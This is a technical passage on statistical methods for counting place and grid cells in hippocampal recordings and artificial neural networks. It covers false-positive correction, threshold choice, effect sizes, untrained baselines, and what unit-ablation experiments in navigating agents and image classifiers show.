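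*INTENSE* shows the same dependence on tuning strength within a single species. It compared its own test, which works directly on the fluorescence signal, with the conventional screen, which detects separate calcium events and computes spatial information from their rates. Of the 8,246 neuron-sessions that the conventional screen accepted, about 40 per cent also passed the *INTENSE* test. These made up about 60 per cent of all the neuron-sessions that passed the *INTENSE* test.

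Those percentages imply that *INTENSE* accepted roughly 5,500 neuron-sessions, or 18 per cent of the total. About 11 per cent passed both tests and about 35 per cent passed at least one, so requiring only one pass instead of two roughly triples the share.

Agreement was much higher among the most significant neurons. The conventional screen confirmed 94 per cent of the 100 most significant place cells in *INTENSE*, and *INTENSE* confirmed 84 per cent of the most significant ones from the conventional screen. The rate maps from the two kinds of signal also became more alike as the significance threshold rose. The choice of method therefore affects a short list of strongly tuned cells less than it affects a total count. But agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than a second pass on new data, because both tests used the same recordings and a neuron could pass both if its activity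 aligned with the path by chance or followed a variable correlated with position.

### Estimating the true share

Some of the variation between reported shares comes from known differences in threshold, and a simple correction can remove it. Dividing the earlier estimate of the number of tuned units by the size of the layer gives the true share, t:

t = (f − a) / (w − a)

Here f is the share of units that pass, a is the false positive rate, w is the power and t is the true share of tuned units. The formula comes from solving f = wt + a(1 − t) for t, where the right side adds the tuned and untuned units that pass. In the layer with 400 tuned units out of 4,096, t is 9.8 per cent. The table shows what a researcher would report at three thresholds if the power were 90, 80 and 70 per cent.

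| Threshold | Share that passes | Corrected, true power | Corrected, assuming full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 26.8% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| 95th percentile | 12.3% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| 99th percentile | 7.7% | 9.8% | 6.8% |

The uncorrected shares for the same layer differ by more than a factor of three. Correcting them with the true power gives the correct share at every threshold. Assuming full power makes the three estimates too low, but they still differ much less than the uncorrected shares.

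The correction matters most for lenient thresholds, such as the 80th percentile used in *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network*. The study recorded neurons in mice on a 4-metre virtual track divided into 20 bins. It centred a five-bin field on the average location of each neuron's activity and computed spatial information within that field. For the null, it used circular time shifts of at least 3 seconds within each run. In the main data set, 32 of 78 neurons (41 per cent) passed, and in five others the share ranged from 28 to 41 per cent.

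With a = 0.20 and full power, the estimated true share in the main data set is (0.41 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 26 per cent. The estimates for the other data sets range from 10 to 26 per cent. The correction widens the relative difference between data sets because it subtracts 20 percentage points from each reported share, which is most of a 28 per cent share but only about half of a 41 per cent share. With 80 per cent power, the estimates for reported shares of 41 and 28 per cent would be 35 and 13 per cent.

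The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The false positive rate is the real one, not just the nominal one. The study chose each neuron's field from its real activity. If the shuffled copies kept that field in the same place instead of finding their own, the real data had an advantage and more than 20 per cent of untuned neurons would pass. At a rate of 30 per cent, the main data set's estimate falls from 26 to 16 per cent.
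- The power is the average over all the tuned units in the layer. It depends on how weak a preference counts as tuning, so the estimated share does too.
- The sample is large enough. With 78 independent neurons, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 26 per cent is about 14 percentage points either way. The smallest data set had only 21 neurons. If 6 of them passed, or 29 per cent, that would be weak evidence of any place cells, since chance alone produces at least 6 passes about 23 per cent of the time.

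Even when these assumptions hold, the formula estimates only how many units are tuned, not which ones. About 11 or 12 of the 32 neurons in the main data set would be false positives, and they would still be classified as place cells. The study's main conclusion does not depend on this classification, because its model predicted each neuron's activity from the activity of the others, without using position, and worked for both place cells and other neurons. The paper also acknowledges that the boundary between the two groups is arbitrary for some neurons.

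The correction also helps separate the effects of score and threshold in the four-method comparison. Assuming full power, the Information method's 47.0 per cent becomes 44 per cent and the Peak method's 34.5 per cent becomes 34 per cent. Extra false positives at the looser threshold therefore explain only about 2 of the 12.5 percentage points between them. The stricter threshold also lowers power, which could explain the rest. If 44 per cent of the neurons were tuned, the Peak method would give its observed share at a power of 77 per cent.

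Correcting for false positives cannot reconcile these shares with the Combination method's 3.9 per cent. That method accepted no untuned cells in the simulations. If it detected 79 per cent of tuned cells, its best rate in the simulations, the corrected estimate would still be only about 5 per cent. The method uses a narrower definition of a place cell, and its chunk shuffle rejects many neurons that meet that definition.

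### Fixed cutoffs in artificial networks

Studies of artificial networks often use fixed cutoffs without a shuffle, so they have no false positive rate to put into the formula. In their 2024 model, Wang and colleagues counted hidden units with spatial information above 5 as place units. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), which shares two authors with that study, used a cutoff of 0.2 but added requirements about the shape of the map. A place unit had to have fewer than three fields, where a field is a connected region above 30 per cent of the map's maximum. The largest field also had to contain at least 35 per cent of the unit's total activity. By these rules, 307 of the network's 2,048 units (15 per cent) were place units.

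The study of clustering models described earlier used shuffled data, but for grid scores. The table compares its criteria with those of the other two studies.

| Study | Units counted | Cutoff | Source of the cutoff | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Place | Spatial information above 5 | Fixed | Mean rate of at least 0.1 Hz |
| *A simple model of co-emergence* | Place | Spatial information above 0.2 | Fixed | Active; fewer than three fields; 35% of activity in the largest |
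| *A simple model of co-emergence* | Grid | Grid score above 0.3, or 0.1 in a parameter sweep | Fixed | Spatial information above 0.2; at least four fields; not a place unit |
| Clustering models | Grid | Highest of 200 cutoffs, one per simulation run | 95th percentile of 500 shuffled scores in each run | None beyond the score |

The two spatial information cutoffs differ by a factor of 25, although the two studies may compute the score slightly differently. The sensory inputs in the 2024 model, which were designed to depend only weakly on location, had an average score of 0.29. If the scales were the same, these inputs would exceed the cutoff in the 2026 model. The 2026 study relies mainly on its extra requirements to separate place units from units with diffuse tuning.

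Wang and colleagues justify their cutoff of 5 by noting that it is about 20 times the inputs' average score. This comparison supports the claim that the network sharpened the spatial tuning it received. It does not test whether a score could arise by chance, because a rarely active unit can have a high score in a short recording. By the earlier approximation, an untuned unit that is on in 1 per cent of time steps has an average score of about 0.2 bits when there are 360 independent samples per bin. Using a cutoff of 0.2 for such units therefore requires far more samples, or a shuffle to check it.

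The number of units counted as grid units can depend heavily on the fixed cutoff chosen. In *A simple model of co-emergence*, 58 units (3 per cent of the network) had a grid score above 0.3, and 542 (26 per cent) had a score above 0.1. According to the paper, the larger group includes units whose fields form triangles locally but become distorted near the walls. The paper used the stricter cutoff for most results and the looser one for a sweep over 1,000 training configurations, so the counts from the two parts are not directly comparable.

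The number of place units varied little between training runs, but the number of grid units varied a lot. Ten networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average of 299 place units, with a standard deviation of 5, and an average of 30 grid units, with a standard deviation of 19. The place-unit count is therefore repeatable under these criteria, although this does not show that the cutoff is right. The variation in grid units makes one of the paper's experiments harder to interpret. In that experiment, removing the rule that each unit must either only excite or only inhibit others reduced the number of grid units from 58 to 3. These counts are about 1.5 standard deviations above and 1.4 below the ten-seed average. Training several seeds with and without the rule would give a more reliable estimate of its effect. The paper also reports that the maps changed from triangular lattices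 to stripes and irregular fields, which is evidence of an effect beyond the count.

### Which units the percentage refers to

Even with a fixed score and cutoff, the reported share depends on the denominator. In a typical run of the 2024 model, about 10 per cent of the hidden units were active (average rate above 0.1 Hz), and about 80 per cent of those scored above 5. Place units therefore made up about 80 per cent of active units, or about 8 per cent of all hidden units.

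The share of place units can be correctly reported as a fraction of active units or of all units. The first figure describes how the active units represent the environment, and the second describes how much of the network takes part in that representation. A comparison between two networks needs the same denominator for both. Suppose training halves the number of active units in a layer but leaves the number of place units unchanged. The share of place units then doubles among active units but stays the same among all units.

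Comparisons with the brain have the same difficulty, because a recording rarely includes every neuron. The 78 neurons in *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons* were all active during the session, so the paper's 41 per cent is closer to a share of active neurons than of all neurons. Grijseels and colleagues excluded an average of 58 per cent of the candidate regions in each imaging session because they did not look like cells. This was sensible, but a stricter or looser selection could change the percentages. A network's 8 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with a published share of hippocampal neurons, and its 80 per cent is comparable only if the activity cutoffs are similar.

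The reported share also grows with the number of environments if a unit counts as a place unit when it qualifies in any of them. Wang and colleagues trained a network in one room and then in a second, and selected active units with spatial information above 5. Of these, 39 fired only in the first room, 94 only in the second and 130 in both, for a total of 169 units in the first room, 224 in the second and 263 in at least one. Some of the increase is real, since different units represent different rooms, but each added room also gives every untuned unit another chance to pass.

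## What a passing unit shows in an artificial network

A unit that passes a valid shuffle test has activity related to position. The test does not show whether the relation is strong, whether training produced it, or whether the network uses it. These limits matter most for networks that receive images, because what an agent sees depends on where it is. For example, a unit that responds to bright rectangles will be more active when the agent is near a window, because the window fills more of the view.

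Almost every active unit in such a network depends on position to some degree, so the null hypothesis is false for nearly the whole layer. The share of units that pass therefore mostly reflects how much data the researcher collected.

### How the share that passes grows with the data

Suppose an agent visits four bins equally often. Within each bin, a unit's activation varies with a standard deviation of 1 because the view changes as the agent turns. Its true average is 1.1 in two bins and 0.9 in the other two, so its true spatial information is 0.007 bits. The samples are independent, so the researcher uses a position shuffle and accepts the unit if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

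| Independent samples | Average score (bits) | Shuffled 95th percentile (bits) | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.0094 | 0.0056 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.0074 | 0.00056 | Over 99.9% |

If all 4,096 units in a layer had a preference of this strength, about 470 would pass with 100 samples, about 3,100 with 1,000 and practically all with 10,000, although the network would be the same each time. Weaker preferences can also pass with more data. A unit with averages of 1.01 and 0.99 has a 76 per cent chance of passing with 100,000 samples, which a simulation can easily supply.

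These units are not false positives, because their activity does depend on position. In the table, this unit's chance of passing rises towards 100 per cent, while an untuned unit's stays at 5 per cent in every row. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure will not remove the unit, since its p-value keeps shrinking as the data grow. Calibrating the screen will reveal no fault, and the unit will pass again on new trajectories.

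The dependence may still be trivial. If the activation is roughly normally distributed, someone using a single activation to guess which half of the arena the agent was in would be right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the unit.

Comparing the shares of place units in two networks therefore requires the same number of independent samples for both. Even then, the comparison is of little use if nearly every unit passes in both networks. The distributions of scores are more informative in that case, because one network's units may be much more strongly tuned than the other's.

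### Setting a minimum effect size

The simplest remedy is to require both a significant result and a minimum score, as *INTENSE* did with its criterion of 0.04 bits. The weakly tuned unit above would almost always fail that criterion in a long recording. The shuffle test is still necessary because, with 100 samples and four bins, about one untuned unit in seven would exceed 0.04 bits.

The right minimum depends on what the researcher wants to claim, so statistics cannot determine it. One way to choose it is to decide how well a unit should distinguish locations. For the guess about the two halves of the arena to be right 70 per cent of the time, the unit's averages must be about 1.52 and 0.48, which corresponds to 0.21 bits. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* uses a minimum close to this, 0.2 bits. The conversion from accuracy to bits depends on how much a unit's activation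 varies within each bin.

### Comparing units with their inputs

A strongly tuned unit may only be passing on tuning from its inputs. In many models, the inputs contain information about position by design. *A simple model of co-emergence* uses 1,024 sensory channels that vary smoothly across a square arena 220 centimetres wide, so nearby locations produce similar inputs. *REMI* goes further by setting the model's grid units to their correct response for the starting location at the start of each training trajectory. Researchers can score these supplied signals the same way as the hidden units and report both, as Wang and colleagues did.

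If the hidden units score higher than the inputs, the network has sharpened the tuning, but it may not have learned to do so. Suppose an input is steady within each of four equally visited bins, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives about 0.15 bits. A unit that subtracts 3 from this input and sets negative values to zero has values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and scores 2 bits, so the threshold alone raises the score about thirteenfold.

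Wang and colleagues describe the geometry behind place fields of this kind. The inputs that a room can produce form a smooth surface in the space of all possible inputs. A ReLU unit without recurrent connections is active only on one side of a flat boundary through that space. Where the boundary cuts off a bulge in the surface, the unit responds to a patch of similar inputs from neighbouring locations, which gives it a place field. In their model, training turns the boundaries to divide the surface in ways that help the network reconstruct its inputs. But a randomly placed boundary can also cut off a patch, so some units should have place fields before any training.

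### Comparing a network with an untrained copy

To find out how much tuning comes from learning, the researcher can give the same architecture random weights and run the whole screen again. The trained and random networks should process the same trajectories. Repeating the screen with several sets of random weights shows how much the result varies by chance. The researcher should also report how many units are active in each network, because training often makes activity sparser.

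*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) made a related comparison by following one type of agent through training. The agent learned to use first-person images to find an invisible reward in a maze. As training progressed, every layer developed a longer tail of units with high spatial information.

Learning within those layers may not account for all of this change. The agent chose its own routes, which changed considerably during training. By the later stages it tended to go to the lower right corner first and then to the reward. Some units respond a fixed number of steps after a visual cue, so more consistent routes alone make them more informative about position. Running the early and late versions of the network on the same set of paths would separate this effect from that of changes in the weights. The network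 was also already partly trained at the start, because the part that processed the images had been trained on navigation beforehand and stayed fixed.

The study also tested agents whose recurrent layer kept its random initial weights while the layers around it learned. With dense visual input, these agents reached the goal in 78 per cent of episodes, compared with 93 per cent for agents with a trained LSTM. With sparse input, the figures were 51 and 56 per cent. A random recurrent layer can therefore pass on enough information for an agent to navigate fairly well.

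*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) compared a trained navigation agent with a different baseline, a network in which some dimensions of the hidden state were constrained to produce specific actions and the rest were random. The study used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly, to measure how closely each network's activity matched the geometry of the agent's path. The trained agent's correlations stayed high across several such combinations, but the baseline's did not. This helps rule out the possibility that any network producing suitable actions would match the path equally well. It does not measure what training adds to an otherwise identical network, because the baseline was not simply an untrained copy.

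### Place units in object-recognition networks

Researchers have also looked for spatial tuning in networks that never learned a spatial task. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on two navigation networks and a four-layer image classifier. Luo and colleagues included untrained networks and also tested whether place units mattered for decoding position.

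Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory in which an agent visited 289 locations on a 17-by-17 grid. At each location, it turned in a full circle and took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart. The researchers fed the resulting 6,936 images into three networks designed for object recognition: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. They tested each network with weights trained on photographs and with random weights. None of the networks had a memory of earlier images or information about movement.

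A unit's place fields had to cover at least 10 pixels of its activation map and at most half of the environment. The criteria also included the number of fields and the highest activation in each. Luo and colleagues did not compare these measures with shuffled data.

A shuffle test might not have changed the results much. Randomly reassigning whole locations would scatter the active pixels and break up large fields, so it could provide a null distribution for field size. But neighbouring locations produce similar images, so any unit whose activation changes smoothly with the image would tend to have larger fields than its shuffled copies. Passing the test would mainly show that the view changes gradually as the agent moves.

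Many units met the criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells (which respond near walls), and most responded to a mixture of position, head direction and nearness to walls. Layers with more of these units did not consistently carry more information about position. Units of these types also appeared in the untrained networks.

Luo and colleagues measured how much positional information each layer contained by training a linear decoder, which predicts the agent's coordinates from a weighted sum of the units' activations. When trained on images from 30 per cent of the locations and tested on the rest, the decoder was far more accurate than guessing at random or always guessing the centre of the room. This was also true for the untrained networks, although the decoder made smaller errors with the trained VGG-16 than with the untrained one.

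They then removed the units with the strongest place tuning, trained a new decoder on the remaining units, and repeated this with larger shares removed. The error barely changed, even with a large proportion of the highest-ranked units gone. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the error more, but the remaining units still allowed some decoding. The units that mattered most to the decoder were therefore not the ones that looked most like place cells.

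Redundancy can explain why so little was lost. Suppose each of 1,000 units is a different random mixture of the same 50 image features, with no noise. Any 50 of these units are normally enough to recover all the features, so a researcher could remove the 950 units with the highest spatial scores, and a linear decoder retrained on the remaining 50 could, in principle, do as well as before.

The comparison with random removal is also harder to interpret if most units in a layer have some spatial tuning, because random removal takes out mostly spatially tuned units too. In that case, the experiment compares losing the most strongly tuned units with losing typical ones, and it cannot show how well a decoder would do without any spatially tuned units.

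### The dispute over what the removals mean

Luo and colleagues concluded that cells resembling place cells will arise in any sufficiently complex network and have no special role in representing space. They argued that researchers should stop cataloguing cell types by what their activity appears to represent. The journal eLife published the paper as a preprint with reviews, and assessed the findings as important but the direct evidence for the conclusion as incomplete.

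The reviewers disagreed about how much the experiments had shown. One found the methods convincing but asked why the study left out grid cells, and suggested that many neuroscientists had already stopped relying on detailed classifications of cells. Another questioned whether the results would hold in other environments, because the virtual room's walls had distinctive features that might make each location unusually easy to recognise. This reviewer also pointed out that place cells keep firing in the dark, which a network that depends entirely on images cannot explain.

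The third reviewer made the most detailed objections:

- The place-cell criteria seemed looser than those usually applied to neurons, and the paper did not use a standard measure such as spatial information.
- Few of the place units were independent of heading, so many might be responding to particular views instead of locations.
- Decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is easy and does not show how a system navigates. A better test would remove tuned units from a network while it performed a navigation task.
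- Finding place units in a non-spatial network provides a useful null model, but the researchers would need to show that neurons in the brain are no better tuned than units in that model.

Sampling views in the same 24 directions at every location rules out units that respond only to heading, but not units that prefer a particular view. For example, a unit that responds to a poster is active only when the agent faces the poster from certain places. Its averaged map can still contain a field, even though the unit doesn't identify the location when the agent faces other directions.

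In their reply, Luo and colleagues said that they were not proposing a model of the brain. They wanted claims about special cell types to be compared with networks that have no spatial purpose. They also rejected the charge that the decoder turned the object-recognition networks into spatial ones, noting that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience and that training the decoder did not change the networks. This defence is sound for the claim that the networks contain positional information, but it does not show that the information would guide behaviour, since the study included no behaviour.

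They planned to blur the images to match rodents' poorer eyesight, vary the environment and test whether the units' place fields changed when the surroundings did. As of December 2025, eLife still listed the paper as not revised. The comparison with random weights is useful whatever the results of those experiments, because it shows that meeting place-cell criteria is not in itself evidence of learning. The broader claim that place cells are unimportant in the brain goes well beyond the evidence.

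### Disrupting units in a navigating agent

The actor-critic study came closer to the experiment the third reviewer wanted, although in a different kind of network. The researchers tested the first layer after the agent's recurrent memory, which has 128 units and showed the strongest spatial tuning. They permuted the output weights of selected units, so the units remained active but sent the wrong signals to the next layer. They did not retrain the agent afterwards.

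| Units disrupted | Success rate | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| 32 with the lowest spatial information | 100% | 1,065 frames |
| 32 with the highest spatial information | About 95% (a fall of 4.9%) | 2,794 frames |

Disrupting the least spatial units did no measurable harm. Disrupting the most spatial units made the average path 2.6 times as long, although the agent still usually reached the goal. Most of this increase came from successful runs that took longer. Runs were capped at 7,200 frames, so even if every failed run counted at that length, failures would add only about 300 of the extra 1,729 frames.

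The paper presents this as a test of whether spatial information is causal to behaviour. The agent relied more on the 32 highest-scoring units than on the 32 lowest-scoring ones, but some of that difference could come from how active the units were rather than from their spatial tuning. The study's score, in bits per time step, does not correct for a unit's average activity. Doubling all of a unit's activations doubles its score, so very active units tend to rank high. A unit that is never active scores zero, and permuting its output weights cannot affect the agent.

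The study reports no comparison with 32 randomly chosen units. A more specific control would disrupt units that are equally active and have equally large output weights, but whose activity depends less on position. If disrupting them did much less damage, the case for spatial tuning as the cause would be considerably stronger.

The relation between tuning and influence also differs between networks. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, hidden units with stronger connections to the network's output tended to be less spatially selective. Some of the less selective units seemed to represent which environment the agent was in. This evidence is correlational and doesn't come from disrupting units, but it is a reason not to assume that the most selective units matter most.

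### Why the two results are compatible

Luo and colleagues removed highly tuned units with little effect, but disrupting highly tuned units in the actor-critic agent made it navigate much less efficiently. The results differed mainly because Luo and colleagues retrained the decoder after each removal, while the agent kept the weights it had already learned. The networks, tasks and scores also differed.

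A unit can be unnecessary for decoding position but essential to the policy an agent has learned. Suppose two units carry the same information about position, and the policy uses only the first. If a researcher removes the first unit and trains a new decoder, the decoder can recover position equally well from the second. If the researcher instead scrambles the first unit's output while keeping the policy fixed, the agent gets lost because its policy does not use the information in the second unit.

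Disrupting the selected units without retraining tests whether the network currently depends on them, while removing them and retraining tests whether the same information is available elsewhere in the layer. A researcher could run both tests on one agent by disrupting the place units, measuring the damage, and then retraining only the later layers while the disruption stays in place. If performance recovers, the agent had been using the place units but could learn to do without them. If performance does not recover after ample retraining, but does when a matched set of other units is disrupted instead, the place units probably carried information that the rest of the layer could not replace.
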